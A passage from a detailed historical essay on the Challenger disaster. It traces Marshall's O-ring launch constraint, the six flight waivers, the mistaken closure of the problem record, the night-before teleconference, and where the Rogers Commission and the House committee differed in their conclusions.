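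The flights gave a mixed verdict. The table shows what engineers found in the boosters afterwards, according to the Commission's list of O-ring damage.

| Mission flown under a waiver | Nozzle joints | Field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F, July 1985 | Heat effect on one primary ring | No damage |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Erosion in two places on one primary ring | No damage |
| 51-J, October 1985 | No damage | No damage |
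| 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion of one primary ring | Blow-by in two joints |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Erosion of both primary rings, with blow-by past one | No damage |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Erosion of one primary ring; blow-by past the other | Erosion of one primary ring |

No secondary ring eroded again, which gives some support to Mulloy's expectation. But gas got past a primary nozzle ring on 61-B and again on 61-C, even though both joints had passed the 200-pound check. Under a waiver that defined the failure as a ring burned through to its backup, these flights could count as successes. The record was titled "O-ring erosion", however, and erosion came back on four of the six flights.

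### What "constraint" meant to different people

Mulloy treated a constraint as a requirement to brief each readiness review, which was met once the managers had discussed the data and accepted it. Keel asked him whether, in practice, the project had simply waived the constraint for every launch. "That is correct," Mulloy said, "on the basis of the presentation at the Flight Readiness Review."

Brian Russell, a program manager at Thiokol, defined a constraint more strictly, as meaning that a launch could not proceed "without everyone's agreement that the problem is under control". He said engineers normally closed a problem only after making a change to prevent or control it and then verifying the change. He regarded the 200-pound leak check as such a corrective action, and thought the agreement to fly 51-F had apparently lifted the constraint.

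The Commission reserved the term "launch constraint" for a safety problem serious enough to justify a decision not to launch. Rogers put it to the Thiokol witnesses more bluntly as "don't fly unless it's fixed or taken care of", although somebody could waive that for a particular flight. This is closest to the 1980 memorandum, in which the default was not to fly, whereas under Mulloy's reading the default was to fly after a briefing.

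The difference mattered in the hearing because Rogers could find no sign that the waivers had led anyone to correct the joint. Mulloy objected that his office had run tests and analysis to support each decision. Both were right about the facts. The joint was not changed, and the 200-pound check was already standard before the constraint existed, but his office did do new work to show that the damage was tolerable.

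Wear called a constraint "a significant event in our system", but he could not tell Ride how many he had waived for 61-C. She said she hoped the answer was one. Wear believed most of the waivers in the motor project concerned the joints or the putty.

Robert Hotz, another commissioner, asked the five Thiokol witnesses whether they had known that NASA was formally waiving a constraint for each flight after 51-B. All five said no. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, had known that the company must resolve the nozzle problem "on a one flight per one flight basis", but not that this required a waiver. The Commission doubted them, pointing out that Thiokol's letters cited A09288 by number. Still, the witnesses may have been telling the truth. Thiokol had to explain every case of erosion before the next flight anyway, so a constraint that Mulloy lifted after the same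 kind of explanation would have seemed routine to them.

### The leak check as a cure

The 51-F entry cited a leak check at 100 pounds, the test that engineers blamed for hiding 51-B's bad ring. Mulloy read the entry aloud to the Commission, then said the 200-pound check had made the project sure of the primary ring. No commissioner asked him about the mismatch. The Commission's list gives 200 pounds for 51-F's nozzle joints, so Mulloy was probably right about the hardware, and the written reason for the waiver was wrong or out of date.

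The entry could be correct in a narrow sense. Gas pumped between the rings pushes the secondary outward, as motor gas would, so even a 100-pound check could seat that ring. But the primary was the ring that had failed. When Walker told Mulloy that he was relying on the secondary ring, Mulloy first denied it and then said, "We were relying on the redundancy, yes."

The figure of 200 pounds came from bench tests. Russell said engineers had tested whether putty could hold 50, 100 and 150 pounds for ten minutes, the time technicians allowed for the pressure to settle. The putty never held 150 pounds for that long, and the engineers added another 50 to be safe. At 200 pounds, the test gas should therefore break through the putty on every check and could leave a hole in it.

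NASA's flight history fits that worry. Keel gave the number of flights with nozzle-joint trouble at each pressure:

| Leak-check pressure at the nozzle joint | Flights | Flights with erosion, blow-by or heat damage | Rate in the Commission's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pounds per square inch | 8 | 1 | 12 percent |
| 100 pounds per square inch | 8 | 5 | 56 percent |
| 200 pounds per square inch | 8 | 7 | 88 percent |

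Five flights in eight is 63 percent, so the middle figure in the Commission's report does not match Keel's count. The first row includes STS-4, whose boosters were never recovered. Field joints followed a similar pattern. Engineers found damage in them on only one of the first nine flights. After the official pressure for those joints went to 200 pounds for 41-B, more than half the flights had field-joint damage.

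Mulloy told Keel that nobody could draw a conclusion from that single variable. The putty and the way crews laid it in the joint had changed over the same period, and the steel segments might have been losing their roundness with reuse. Wear added that engineers at Marshall and Thiokol had tried and failed to find the factor responsible. The objection is fair, and the counts cannot prove that the leak check caused the extra damage. The Commission itself listed further changes at Kennedy, including an end to on-site O-ring inspections and a new contractor for booster assembly.

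There was direct evidence of how the leak check could contribute to erosion. Before a test firing in Utah on 9 May 1985, people photographed holes that the check had blown through the putty. The gas had also carried grease from the O-ring through to the inside of the motor, where it was visible. Russell had suggested in April 1984 that the higher leak-check pressure might increase the chance of erosion, and he later told the Commission that Thiokol knew the damage had become more frequent.

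Russell and Mulloy defended the 200-pound check. Russell said that blowholes were undesirable but that it was more important to know that the primary ring was good. Mulloy said that even the Marshall engineers who worried about blowholes would not have recommended a lower pressure. This was a reasonable argument for keeping the test but a poor one for lifting the constraint, because it means that the project was accepting more frequent burning in exchange for a better inspection. On 2 July, Moore heard only that the higher pressure would reduce the burning.

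### The calculation behind the waivers

The other support for the waivers was the mathematical model that Mark Salita of Thiokol had developed. The earlier version assumed that the primary ring would seal. After 51-B, engineers extended the model to cover a primary ring that never sealed, and the predicted worst-case erosion of a secondary nozzle ring rose to 0.075 inches, almost nineteen times the February figure of 0.004. The project considered the new figure acceptable too.

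Mulloy said that the revised analysis matched the damage on 51-B very well, but this was weak support because the engineers had revised the analysis to account for 51-B. He also insisted that the old model was "absolutely correct" for a ring that seals, then withdrew the word "absolutely" when Keel challenged it. Keel said he would not have expected the project to go straight back to its analytical methods for confidence after they had been so wrong. Mulloy replied that this was why the project had run more tests and expanded the model.

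Feynman's criticism that the model's results could easily be too low by a factor of two applies to the new worst-case figure of 0.075 inches. Twice that is 0.150 inches, which is more than the 0.125 inches that the 51-F entry treated as safe. According to McDonald's account of the hot-gas tests, no ring failed at 0.125 inches or less. One still sealed after losing 0.150 inches, but two others failed, at 0.145 and 0.160. If Feynman was right about the scatter, the worst case fell in the range where some rings held and others did not.

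McDonald had more confidence in the model, which he said had predicted the results of small test motors to within about 12 percent. An error of that size would put the worst case at only 0.084 inches, well within the tested limit. But the test joints did not rotate and were a fraction of the width of a 12-foot booster, so the small motors could not establish how accurate the model was for a real joint. Everyone also knew that the booster segments were slightly out of round, but the project had not allowed for this, which Mulloy called "an obvious oversight".

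Hotz told Mulloy that "your criteria for safe flight went up too" as the damage grew, and that when a ring lost more than the expected maximum, the project found still some margin left. Mulloy agreed that this was true for the case without a primary seal, but again cited the 200-pound check as part of the reasoning.

### Why Houston and Washington did not know

Marshall never told Level II in Houston about the constraint, although NASA's reporting rules required it to. Ride asked Mulloy whether he had reported at the higher reviews that he had waived a constraint on the nozzle joint. He said he had not. He was sure he had covered the recurring problem, but said "we didn't address it in highlighted launch constraint, waive launch constraint". The Commission searched the briefing papers for the later flights and found no mention of the constraint or any of the waivers.

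Houston had also given up one way of finding out in March 1983, when it ended most routine problem reports to Level II. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, proposed the change, and an official signed it on behalf of Lunney, then head of Level II. Raines said after the accident that he had wanted to streamline a system that was no longer productive once the shuttle was operational. The Commission found it hard to understand why a safety director had proposed the cut, and found Level II's approval even harder to understand.

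Marshall still sent a monthly list of open problems to many recipients, but only one copy went to Johnson, to an engineer in the flight control division. A Rockwell contractor there received statistics on the problems, without descriptions. Johnson's own safety directorate received nothing. Marshall was still at fault for not reporting the constraint, because that duty was separate from the routine reports Houston had given up. But because so little of this information reached Houston, nobody there was likely to learn of the constraint any other way.

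Rogers asked Mulloy whom he had told about the 51-B ring. "Everyone, sir," Mulloy replied. Managers at Headquarters had heard about the damage within a week, but they did not know that Marshall had made it a launch constraint or that the booster project was waiving the constraint for each flight. They did not always hear about later damage either. On 61-A, gas blew past the primary rings of two field joints, and nobody mentioned it at the Level I review for 61-B.

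### The Headquarters briefing of 19 August

Headquarters received a much fuller account on 19 August 1985, eight days before 51-I. McDonald told the Commission that Thiokol managers were already due in Washington to discuss a fire at their plant when someone, probably Weeks, asked them to cover the nozzle joint too. McDonald and his colleagues decided to present the whole history of the seals and to emphasize the field joint. Marshall's staff went over the charts with them beforehand, and Mulloy joined them in Washington.

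The Commission reproduced Thiokol's conclusions, including that a field joint's secondary ring might not seal the motor if the primary leaked. Thiokol called the lack of a good secondary seal there "most critical" and wanted ways to reduce joint rotation "as soon as possible". It concluded that flying could safely continue as long as every joint passed a 200-pound leak check, was free of contamination and squeezed its O-rings enough. Thiokol also stated on the charts that all the erosion had occurred where gas paths formed through the putty, and that the leak check it required for safe flight was one cause of those paths.

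Ten days earlier, Russell had sent Marshall an estimate of how long the secondary O-ring could serve as a backup in the field joint. If the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, there was a very high probability that the secondary would hold. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds the chance was lower, and from 330 to 600 it was small. Boisjoly had based these intervals on the pressure curve and a limited number of tests. When Walker asked Mulloy whether "high probability" meant 90 percent or 70 percent, Mulloy said he did not know.

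The same letter contained the results of bench tests in which cold rubber failed to spring back, but the effect of cold was easy to miss at the briefing. McDonald's first point on the field joint concerned the "resiliency" of the rings, meaning their ability to follow the moving metal. General Donald Kutyna, a commissioner, asked whether the audience would have understood that resiliency depended on temperature. McDonald conceded that they might have missed the connection.

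This briefing makes it hard to blame everything on what Marshall left out. Headquarters now had the full list of damaged joints and a written warning about the field joint, and the Commission judged this enough to require corrective action before the next flight. But headquarters managers also had the manufacturer's recommendation to continue flying. McDonald thought they took the problem seriously and supported a team to fix it. He did not expect them to ask about the joint before each launch unless the previous flight had shown something new.

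### The engineers' warnings

At Thiokol, Boisjoly had already concluded that 51-B changed the case for flying. On 22 July he wrote that if the company did not find a solution soon, NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. In a 31 July memorandum to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, he wrote that the company had mistakenly accepted the position "to fly without fear of failure" while it studied ways to reduce the erosion, and that this position had now drastically changed because of the nozzle joint. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* print the memorandum in full.

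Boisjoly reasoned, as Ride later would, that the same failure could happen in a field joint, where the secondary ring could not follow the opening gap and might never come under pressure. It would then be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". Thiokol had set up an unofficial team on 19 July, but Boisjoly described it as essentially nonexistent. He asked for a full-time team with real authority and the field joint as its first priority, but he did not ask Thiokol to stop the flights. His manager, Jack Kapp, signed the memorandum in agreement.

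Lund announced a task force on 20 August, the day after the Washington briefing. In a memorandum on 22 August, also in the Online Ethics Center collection, Arnold Thompson recommended a stopgap of the thickest possible shims and a slightly fatter O-ring, 0.292 inches instead of 0.280. In his example this nearly doubled the squeeze on the ring. Thompson later told the Commission that Thiokol had not gone to a larger ring because it could overfill its groove in the joints that Thiokol closed at the factory, where the insulation cured at 325°F. Using the larger ring only in the field joints would have avoided that problem, but some people feared that workers would confuse two rings of nearly the same size.

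At the end of August the company sent NASA 43 ideas for improving the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering, was also impatient. On 5 September he told Mulloy that the work seemed to have a lower priority than he thought it should.

By October, members of the task force were complaining that their own company was obstructing them. Robert Ebeling, who managed the group responsible for the seals, opened his report of 1 October with the word "HELP!" He wrote that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means" and was producing more paperwork than engineering data. Only eight to ten engineers were committed to the task force. Three days later, Boisjoly wrote that even NASA could see the team was being blocked, and that NASA was sending an engineer to stay at the plant.

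Kilminster told the Commission that he responded by calling a meeting of the team and its supporting departments. He said part of the dispute was over the team's wish to bypass the rules for handling flight hardware, which he would not allow because he feared the hardware would be damaged. He thought the work went better after the meeting, but Boisjoly still described the lack of support as a big source of frustration.

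Boisjoly recalled that two or three times a week during November and December, Ebeling told the seal team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. No one had gone that far in writing. When a commissioner asked Ebeling whether he had said this to others, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Mulloy, who was lifting the constraint for each flight in those months, testified that nobody had ever discussed with him whether to stop flying and fix the joint.

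## December 1985 to 28 January 1986: the record is closed and Challenger flies

In the same weeks that Ebeling was telling colleagues to stop shipping motors, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem. The request resulted from the December call of the Problem Review Board, a monthly telephone conference in which Marshall's motor office and its contractors reviewed open entries in the Problem Assessment System. On that call, Marshall's staff asked Thiokol to close old problems, particularly those open for six months or more. Jim Thomas of Wear's office later confirmed to Rogers Commission investigators that he had passed on this instruction. Russell understood that it came from Kingsbury, who was not on the call. Three months earlier, Kingsbury had complained that work on the seals had too low a priority.

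Thiokol put both the nozzle-joint and field-joint problems on its list, although only the field-joint problem had been open for the required six months. The field-joint record dated from February 1984. Marshall had recorded the nozzle-joint problem on 10 July 1985, so in early December it had been open for just under five months.

### A request to close an unsolved problem

Russell wrote to McDonald on 6 December, proposing that Thiokol ask for closure. He remembered the call as "around the 9th", so he was probably off by a few days. The Commission counted 17 reasons in his memo, including test results, plans for more tests and the work of the seal task force. Thiokol had no fix. The task force had ideas for keeping hot gas off the rings and hoped to try one in a full-scale test motor in January. Thiokol's December status report on the field joint recorded one hot-gas test, after which the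 engineers thought they needed to redesign the test chamber.

McDonald told Wear openly in his letter of 10 December that the problems would not be resolved "for some time", but he still asked Marshall to take them off the board's agenda. He enclosed Thiokol's August plan for improving the seals and cited the problems by their Marshall numbers, including the one that carried the launch constraint.

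The Thiokol witnesses said the request was meant to save time. Ebeling said they were reporting the same problem in three places. McDonald said the board had been reading the same entries every month for two years, and the list had grown so thick that people had stopped paying attention. He wanted more people solving the problem and fewer tracking it. Even Boisjoly, who had written the bluntest warnings, called the change "a simple matter of bookkeeping". They all expected the readiness reviews to keep covering the O-rings.

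This account is believable, because the engineers who most wanted a new joint had no reason to hide the problem. But Marshall's quality staff worked from the register when they checked those reviews, so closing the entry also weakened the safeguard Thiokol was relying on. Russell testified that he had not realized closing the entry could remove a constraint.

Rogers asked Russell why he would propose closing a problem while he was still working out how to fix it. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. Robert Rummel, a commissioner with an airline background, replied that his answer explained the memo but did not make sense of it. Joseph Sutter, a commissioner from Boeing, asked why Thiokol had not left such a critical item on the list "and have everybody get bugged by it".

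### How the register came to show a closure

On 18 December, the staff who ran the register entered "contractor closure received" on each of the problems in McDonald's letter. On 24 December, Wear wrote to Thiokol that its closure record was "very poor". By his count, Thiokol had 20 open problems and had closed only one in six months. He asked for "more timely closures".

Wear told the Commission that he had wanted solutions, not paperwork. He and Mulloy both testified that they had discussed and rejected McDonald's proposal. Wear said he valued the register as the quality organization's double check in case the project overlooked something. When Feynman asked which document contained his refusal, Wear answered that he had never replied to McDonald's letter and "therefore, the system stands". Russell had expected to hear the decision at the next board meeting, but as McDonald remembered it,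 the participants cancelled that meeting, and the next one would have been in February.

The final entry, dated 23 January 1986, read "This problem is considered closed" and cited Thiokol's August plan and a Thiokol letter giving the reasons for closure. Staff made the same entry on the field-joint record. The August plan was a plan for finding a solution, and it met neither of the 1980 rule's conditions for ending a constraint.

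Mulloy and Wear called the closure an error. They blamed the people who ran the register, and Wear named Jack Fletcher, whom Thiokol's letter on the closures addressed as a Rockwell employee. The record partly supports them. A closure needed Wear's agreement. His name was printed on the approval line, but he had not initialed the entry, and the February 1986 printout still listed the problem as open. Mulloy argued that the problem therefore remained open until Wear agreed to close it. Sutter asked whether people reading the register looked for all the signatures, and Mulloy said they did not.

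The register's staff can fairly be said to have made an "error", but they had some reason for what they did. Marshall had asked for closures, Thiokol had offered one, and the two managers who objected had not recorded their objection. Mulloy called the error "a failure of the human being within the system". Rogers answered that if one letter and one person could close a constraint after years of concern, the whole system had failed.

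### The reviews for mission 51-L

The closure overlapped with the readiness reviews for Challenger's flight, and the order of events shows which entry could have affected them.

| Date | Problem record | Launch reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 1985 | McDonald asks Wear to close the O-ring problems | |
| 11 December | | Level I review for 61-C, the last flight with a recorded waiver |
| 18 December | "Contractor closure received" | |
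| 9 January 1986 | | Kilminster certifies the boosters for 51-L |
| 15 January | | Level I review for 51-L |
| 23 January | "This problem is considered closed" | Moore declares 51-L ready, subject to remaining open work |
| 25 January | | L-1 meeting |

The 23 January entry came eight days after the Level I review, so it cannot explain why the O-rings were not discussed there. If an entry in the register misled the quality staff, it must have been the one from 18 December. The printout supports this, because it gives 18 December as the date the constraint closed. The timing would also explain why 61-C has a waiver on the record and 51-L does not.

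Wear said the quality staff gave no "heads up" about the O-rings at his review or Mulloy's for 51-L, because the register showed the matter as closed. Nobody from the project office initialed the record. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of paper from the 51-L reviews, including the certificates that Kilminster and Mulloy signed.

The closure only partly explains that silence. Houston and Washington had not heard about the constraint while it was open, and an open record would not have forced Mulloy to tell them this time. Aldrich testified that Level II had a separate system for logging flight anomalies, which the projects had to close out formally. When he checked it after the accident, he found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no reports had reached him through it.

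Mulloy told the Commission that he raised the O-rings at the L-1 meeting. He said that workers had taken apart the joints from 61-C two or three days earlier and that he reported 0.004 inches of erosion. The Commission found no technical issues recorded in the documents from that meeting and called the conflict with his testimony disturbing. Marshall never gave the 61-C damage a problem number. Kehrli asked whether this was because the O-ring problem had already been closed. Wear could not say, and Mulloy guessed that the accident had interrupted the paperwork.

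### Six waivers or seven

Mulloy and Wear testified that they had believed the constraint still applied to 51-L. When Keel asked Mulloy whether he had in effect waived it for that flight, Mulloy said, "That is correct." But the record contains no waiver for 51-L, and after the closure it no longer listed a constraint that would have required one.

The two versions give different numbers of waivers, and the Commission's report contains both. One passage states that Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight after 10 July 1985, which makes seven waivers including Challenger's. The formal findings refer to six consecutive waivers before 51-L, which then flew "without any record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint". Sources that give seven add a waiver for Challenger, on Mulloy's word, to the six entered in the register.

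Six is the better count of the waivers, because 51-L did not have one by Mulloy's own account of how they worked. He testified that each waiver rested on a presentation at the readiness review, and the papers for 51-L contain no such presentation on the O-rings. He may have believed that his earlier reasons still applied, but there is no sign that anyone presented them again or compared them with the latest damage.

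### The teleconference of 27 January

NASA called off a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a very cold night. Early in the afternoon of the 27th, Wear asked a Thiokol manager at Kennedy whether the company was worried, given what it had said about cold after 51-C. The manager telephoned Utah, where Ebeling called the seal engineers together. By late afternoon, McDonald, who was at Kennedy for the launch, had a forecast of 22°F at about six in the morning and 26°F at launch time.

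Thiokol raised its concerns in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who headed that office and was Mulloy's superior, thought the company was only raising questions that needed more work.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rings harder and slower to seal. He compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A late seal would leave the primary ring exposed to hot gas while the joint was opening and the secondary ring was becoming less dependable. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature on 51-C and the lowest in the flight record.

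For nearly two years, managers had cleared flights because the damage was within the "data base", and now the contractor was asking them to stay within the data base for temperature. Wear and Kilminster both conceded to the Commission that the program had no experience of a launch that cold, but Kilminster said that every launch extended the data base to some extent.

The Marshall managers attacked the recommendation. Participants pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C had been blacker and had spread farther, but when they asked him to put numbers on his concern, he could not. They were comparing only the flights with damage. When the Commission counted undamaged flights as well, the pattern was much clearer. Field joints had suffered heat damage or blow-by on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the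 20 at 66°F or above. (The 20 include STS-4, whose boosters nobody could inspect.)

Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He said that with a 53°F limit they might not be able to launch until April. George Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes to confer privately with his colleagues.

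The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that if it failed, the secondary ring would be in position to seal.

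The erosion argument had two weaknesses. By the figures Mulloy later cited, the factor was about two and a half, not three. He also told the Commission that the damaged rings had been tested at ordinary temperatures, so the tests could not show how a cold ring would behave. Thiokol did have two tests at 30°F in which a ring had held pressure, but Boisjoly later said that the test rig did not move as a real joint did and had never been meant to show whether a joint would seal.

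At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, McDonald told the NASA managers he would not sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call and said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

### Why the program office did not hear

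Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas were driving back the booster recovery ships and that NASA could lose the parachutes. They did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Reinartz later confirmed, when Hotz asked him, that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

Mulloy defended the decision by saying that the boosters were a Level III responsibility, that the disagreement had ended in a recommendation to launch, and that nobody was breaking a launch rule. In his judgment, no waiver had been required. At about 5 a.m., he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the two organizations had resolved the issue. Lucas was outside the chain of command for the launch and did not pass this on. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified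 that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of that limit.

Challenger lifted off that morning with its field joints at about 31°F, by the Commission's estimate, which was 22 degrees colder than on 51-C.

### What an open constraint would have changed

The closed record did not mislead the people on the teleconference. Mulloy did not know about the closure, and the Thiokol witnesses said they had not known about the constraint. Reinartz and Mulloy chose not to tell Aldrich about the matter that night, so the closure was not what kept it from him. The engineers were also arguing about the field joint, whose record had never included a constraint.

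Rogers asked Mulloy whether he would have reacted the same way on the teleconference if the error had not occurred and the constraint had still been listed as open. "Yes, sir," Mulloy said. David Acheson, another commissioner, suggested that the formal status had made no difference, because the project would have cited the 200-pound leak check and carried on. Mulloy agreed that the leak check had contained the problem. Kilminster also did not believe that knowing about the constraint would have changed his recommendation. These answers were hypothetical, but they fit what Mulloy had done on the six previous flights.

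The closure removed one scheduled occasion for Wear and Mulloy to write down why the seals were safe to fly in the weeks before the launch. The reviewers would probably have repeated the reasons they had used for 61-C. But a written case based on the leak check would have given Thiokol's engineers something specific to challenge when the forecast changed, because the check could not show how quickly a cold ring would seal at ignition.

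If managers had enforced the constraint as written, it could also have settled who had to prove what. Under the 1980 rule, an open problem stopped the launch unless someone could show that it would not occur. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers instead had to prove that the joint would fail. Lund testified that the company had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove it, and Lund changed his recommendation.

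Keel suggested to Mulloy that the whole argument about whether the primary ring would seal had taken place under a launch constraint. Mulloy replied, "I didn't think of it in those terms at that time."

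## 1986: what the Rogers Commission and Congress concluded

Keel asked Mulloy that question on 2 May 1986, at the Rogers Commission's last hearing. Its investigators had discovered the launch constraint only after the public hearings, so this was the Commission's first chance to ask Mulloy and Wear about the waivers.

Randy Kehrli told the Commission how the staff had found it. In an interview at Thiokol, an investigator learned that the company kept an internal monthly report on problems from each flight. Some entries cited the number of a matching record at Marshall. The staff asked George Hardy and, Kehrli believed, Mulloy about these numbers. Marshall then searched its files and produced the records for the nozzle joint and the field joint.

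Rogers closed the session because he wanted an informal discussion of documents, and said the Commission would publish the testimony later. Mulloy and Wear each had a book of 35 attachments on the history of the O-rings and four on the constraint. Rogers first asked why the Commission had not heard about the constraint. Mulloy explained the register and recalled his earlier testimony that the readiness reviews had covered the O-ring damage. But a review could cover the damage without disclosing that it had formally barred the shuttle from flying. The testimony does not show that Marshall hid the record. Mulloy regarded a constraint as a reminder to brief the reviewers, so he may not have thought it worth mentioning separately.

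Sutter asked whether the register still showed the mistaken closure. Three months after the accident, Wear replied, "We haven't gone back and fixed the books." The Commission's report is dated 6 June, five weeks after this hearing.

### The findings on tracking and risk

The Commission found that NASA's system for tracking anomalies had failed because it allowed flights to continue despite persistent erosion and blow-by, and had failed again in "the strange sequence of six consecutive launch constraint waivers" before Challenger's final flight.

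The register listed the nozzle-joint problem as open until it was mistakenly closed before 51-L. Better tracking could have prevented that error, but it would not have changed Mulloy's six decisions to waive the launch constraint.

The Commission also objected to how NASA decided which anomalies to track. Managers continued to track only those "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so major problems could drop out of the reports. Wear had explained on 2 May that Marshall's Problem Review Board checked whether each item was within the data base, and that the readiness review then covered it. Rogers called the phrase "sort of a slick way of just getting over the problem".

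The data-base test measured how unfamiliar the damage was rather than how dangerous it was. Eugene Covert, another commissioner, asked Mulloy whether accepting erosion meant giving up some of the designers' intended safety margin. Mulloy agreed that it did, but the test did not account for that loss.

Feynman had criticized this reasoning at a hearing on 3 April, a month before the session on the waivers, calling the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". He said that when the shuttle flew with eroded O-rings and nothing happened, people assumed the next flight was less risky and lowered their standards a little. The Commission adopted the point as a finding, writing that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'"

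Arithmetic supports Feynman. If the joint had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the shuttle would still be more likely than not to survive six flights in a row. The six flights under a waiver were therefore weak evidence that the joint was safe.

Mulloy had told the Commission that earlier flights only confirmed what tests and calculations had shown. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) includes his testimony of 17 June, which is closer to Feynman's description. He said the rationale presented to him was that the damage had occurred before, on STS-2, and that the latest damage "wasn't as bad, therefore it was an acceptable risk".

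### The silent safety staff

After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The Commission titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody thought to invite a safety, reliability or quality engineer to the teleconference on 27 January, and the Mission Management Team had no safety representative during the countdown.

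At Headquarters, the chief engineer, Milton Silveira, was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 percent of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent. Johnson had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that Bunn's staff were supposed to check. Staff numbers had fallen as the flight rate rose. The Commission thought NASA had made these cuts because it expected routine flights to need less safety work once it declared the shuttle operational. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had lapsed by 1981. After that, the Commission wrote, the shuttle program had no focal point for flight safety.

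At Marshall, the quality staff who were supposed to raise the constraint at the readiness reviews worked under Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering. According to Russell, Kingsbury wanted the list of open problems shorter. There is no evidence that he asked anyone to close the O-ring record.

The Commission believed that an effective safety organization might have prevented the accident. To do so, its staff would have needed the power to judge managers' reasons for lifting the constraint. In 1985 the quality staff checked only that managers had discussed the constraint. A larger and more independent staff making the same check would probably have found nothing wrong with the six waivers.

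The House committee was more specific, faulting the safety staff for not controlling the problem-tracking systems or challenging the engineering analysis of the seals. It also noted that the chief engineer's office, which represented safety and quality at Headquarters, took part in the readiness reviews. However, a safety representative without an independent analysis had little to add to those reviews.

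### Where the House committee disagreed

The House Committee on Science and Technology approved its own report on 7 October 1986 and submitted it on 29 October. It had heard 60 witnesses over ten days and could search all of the Commission's documents. The committee authorized NASA's funds and oversaw its work, so it was not a neutral observer. But it accepted that Congress had contributed to the pressure for 24 flights a year, and it said this pressure had led directly to unsafe launch operations.

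The committee agreed with the Commission on most points. Both concluded that a faulty field joint had destroyed Challenger, that NASA and Thiokol had not fully understood how the joint worked, and that neither had responded adequately to the warnings. The committee called NASA's safety, reliability and quality programs "grossly inadequate".

The House committee disagreed with the Rogers Commission about the main cause. The Commission had emphasized failures of communication and concluded that a launch was "highly unlikely" if the decision makers had known all the facts. The committee wrote that the underlying problem "was not poor communication or inadequate procedures" but "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top NASA and contractor personnel. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, and that the managers had failed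 to understand or accept how serious the problem was.

The committee added that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. This slightly overstates the case, because Ebeling had told his colleagues at Thiokol to stop shipping motors, though he had not taken the matter to NASA. The committee also found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed anything they considered significant. It believed they had passed on their own mistaken judgment of the problem.

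In *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of the same report, the committee dated the neglect to 8 March 1984, when NASA and Thiokol accepted an "allowable degree of erosion". The committee said this meant accepting "an allowable percentage of failure". By this account, the decisive mistake came sixteen months before the launch constraint, and the 1985 waivers continued it.

The Commission had evidence that important people were uninformed. Silveira said that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a true backup, he would have insisted on starting a design change immediately. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal". But Henry Quong, who handled reliability and quality in Silveira's office, had attended the Headquarters briefing of 19 August 1985. The Commission found that this briefing called for corrective action, which fits the House committee's diagnosis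 better than the Commission's own emphasis on communication.

The two bodies also disagreed about the night before the launch. The House committee agreed that Marshall's managers should have told Aldrich and Moore about the teleconference, but found no evidence that doing so would have changed the outcome. It based this on how Aldrich and Moore handled a warning about ice on the pad. Rockwell, the orbiter contractor, refused to give an unqualified recommendation to launch because of the ice. Aldrich asked NASA's own orbiter manager and engineering directors for their recommendations, and accepted them. The committee reasoned that he and Moore would also have deferred to the booster specialists, especially as Thiokol's managers had recommended the launch in writing.

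This inference is reasonable for Aldrich and Moore, but it does not cover Gene Thomas, the launch director, who testified that he would have stopped the launch. The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, because the Commission considered managers who knew all the facts, including the full history of the joint, while the House committee considered managers who heard only about that night's argument.

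The House committee rejected the Commission's explanation within five months of the Commission's report, but that explanation still became the familiar one. *Power to Explore*, the history of Marshall that contains the chapter *The Challenger Accident*, argues that journalists and academics relied on the Commission's evidence and mostly added analysis to support its "bad communication" thesis.

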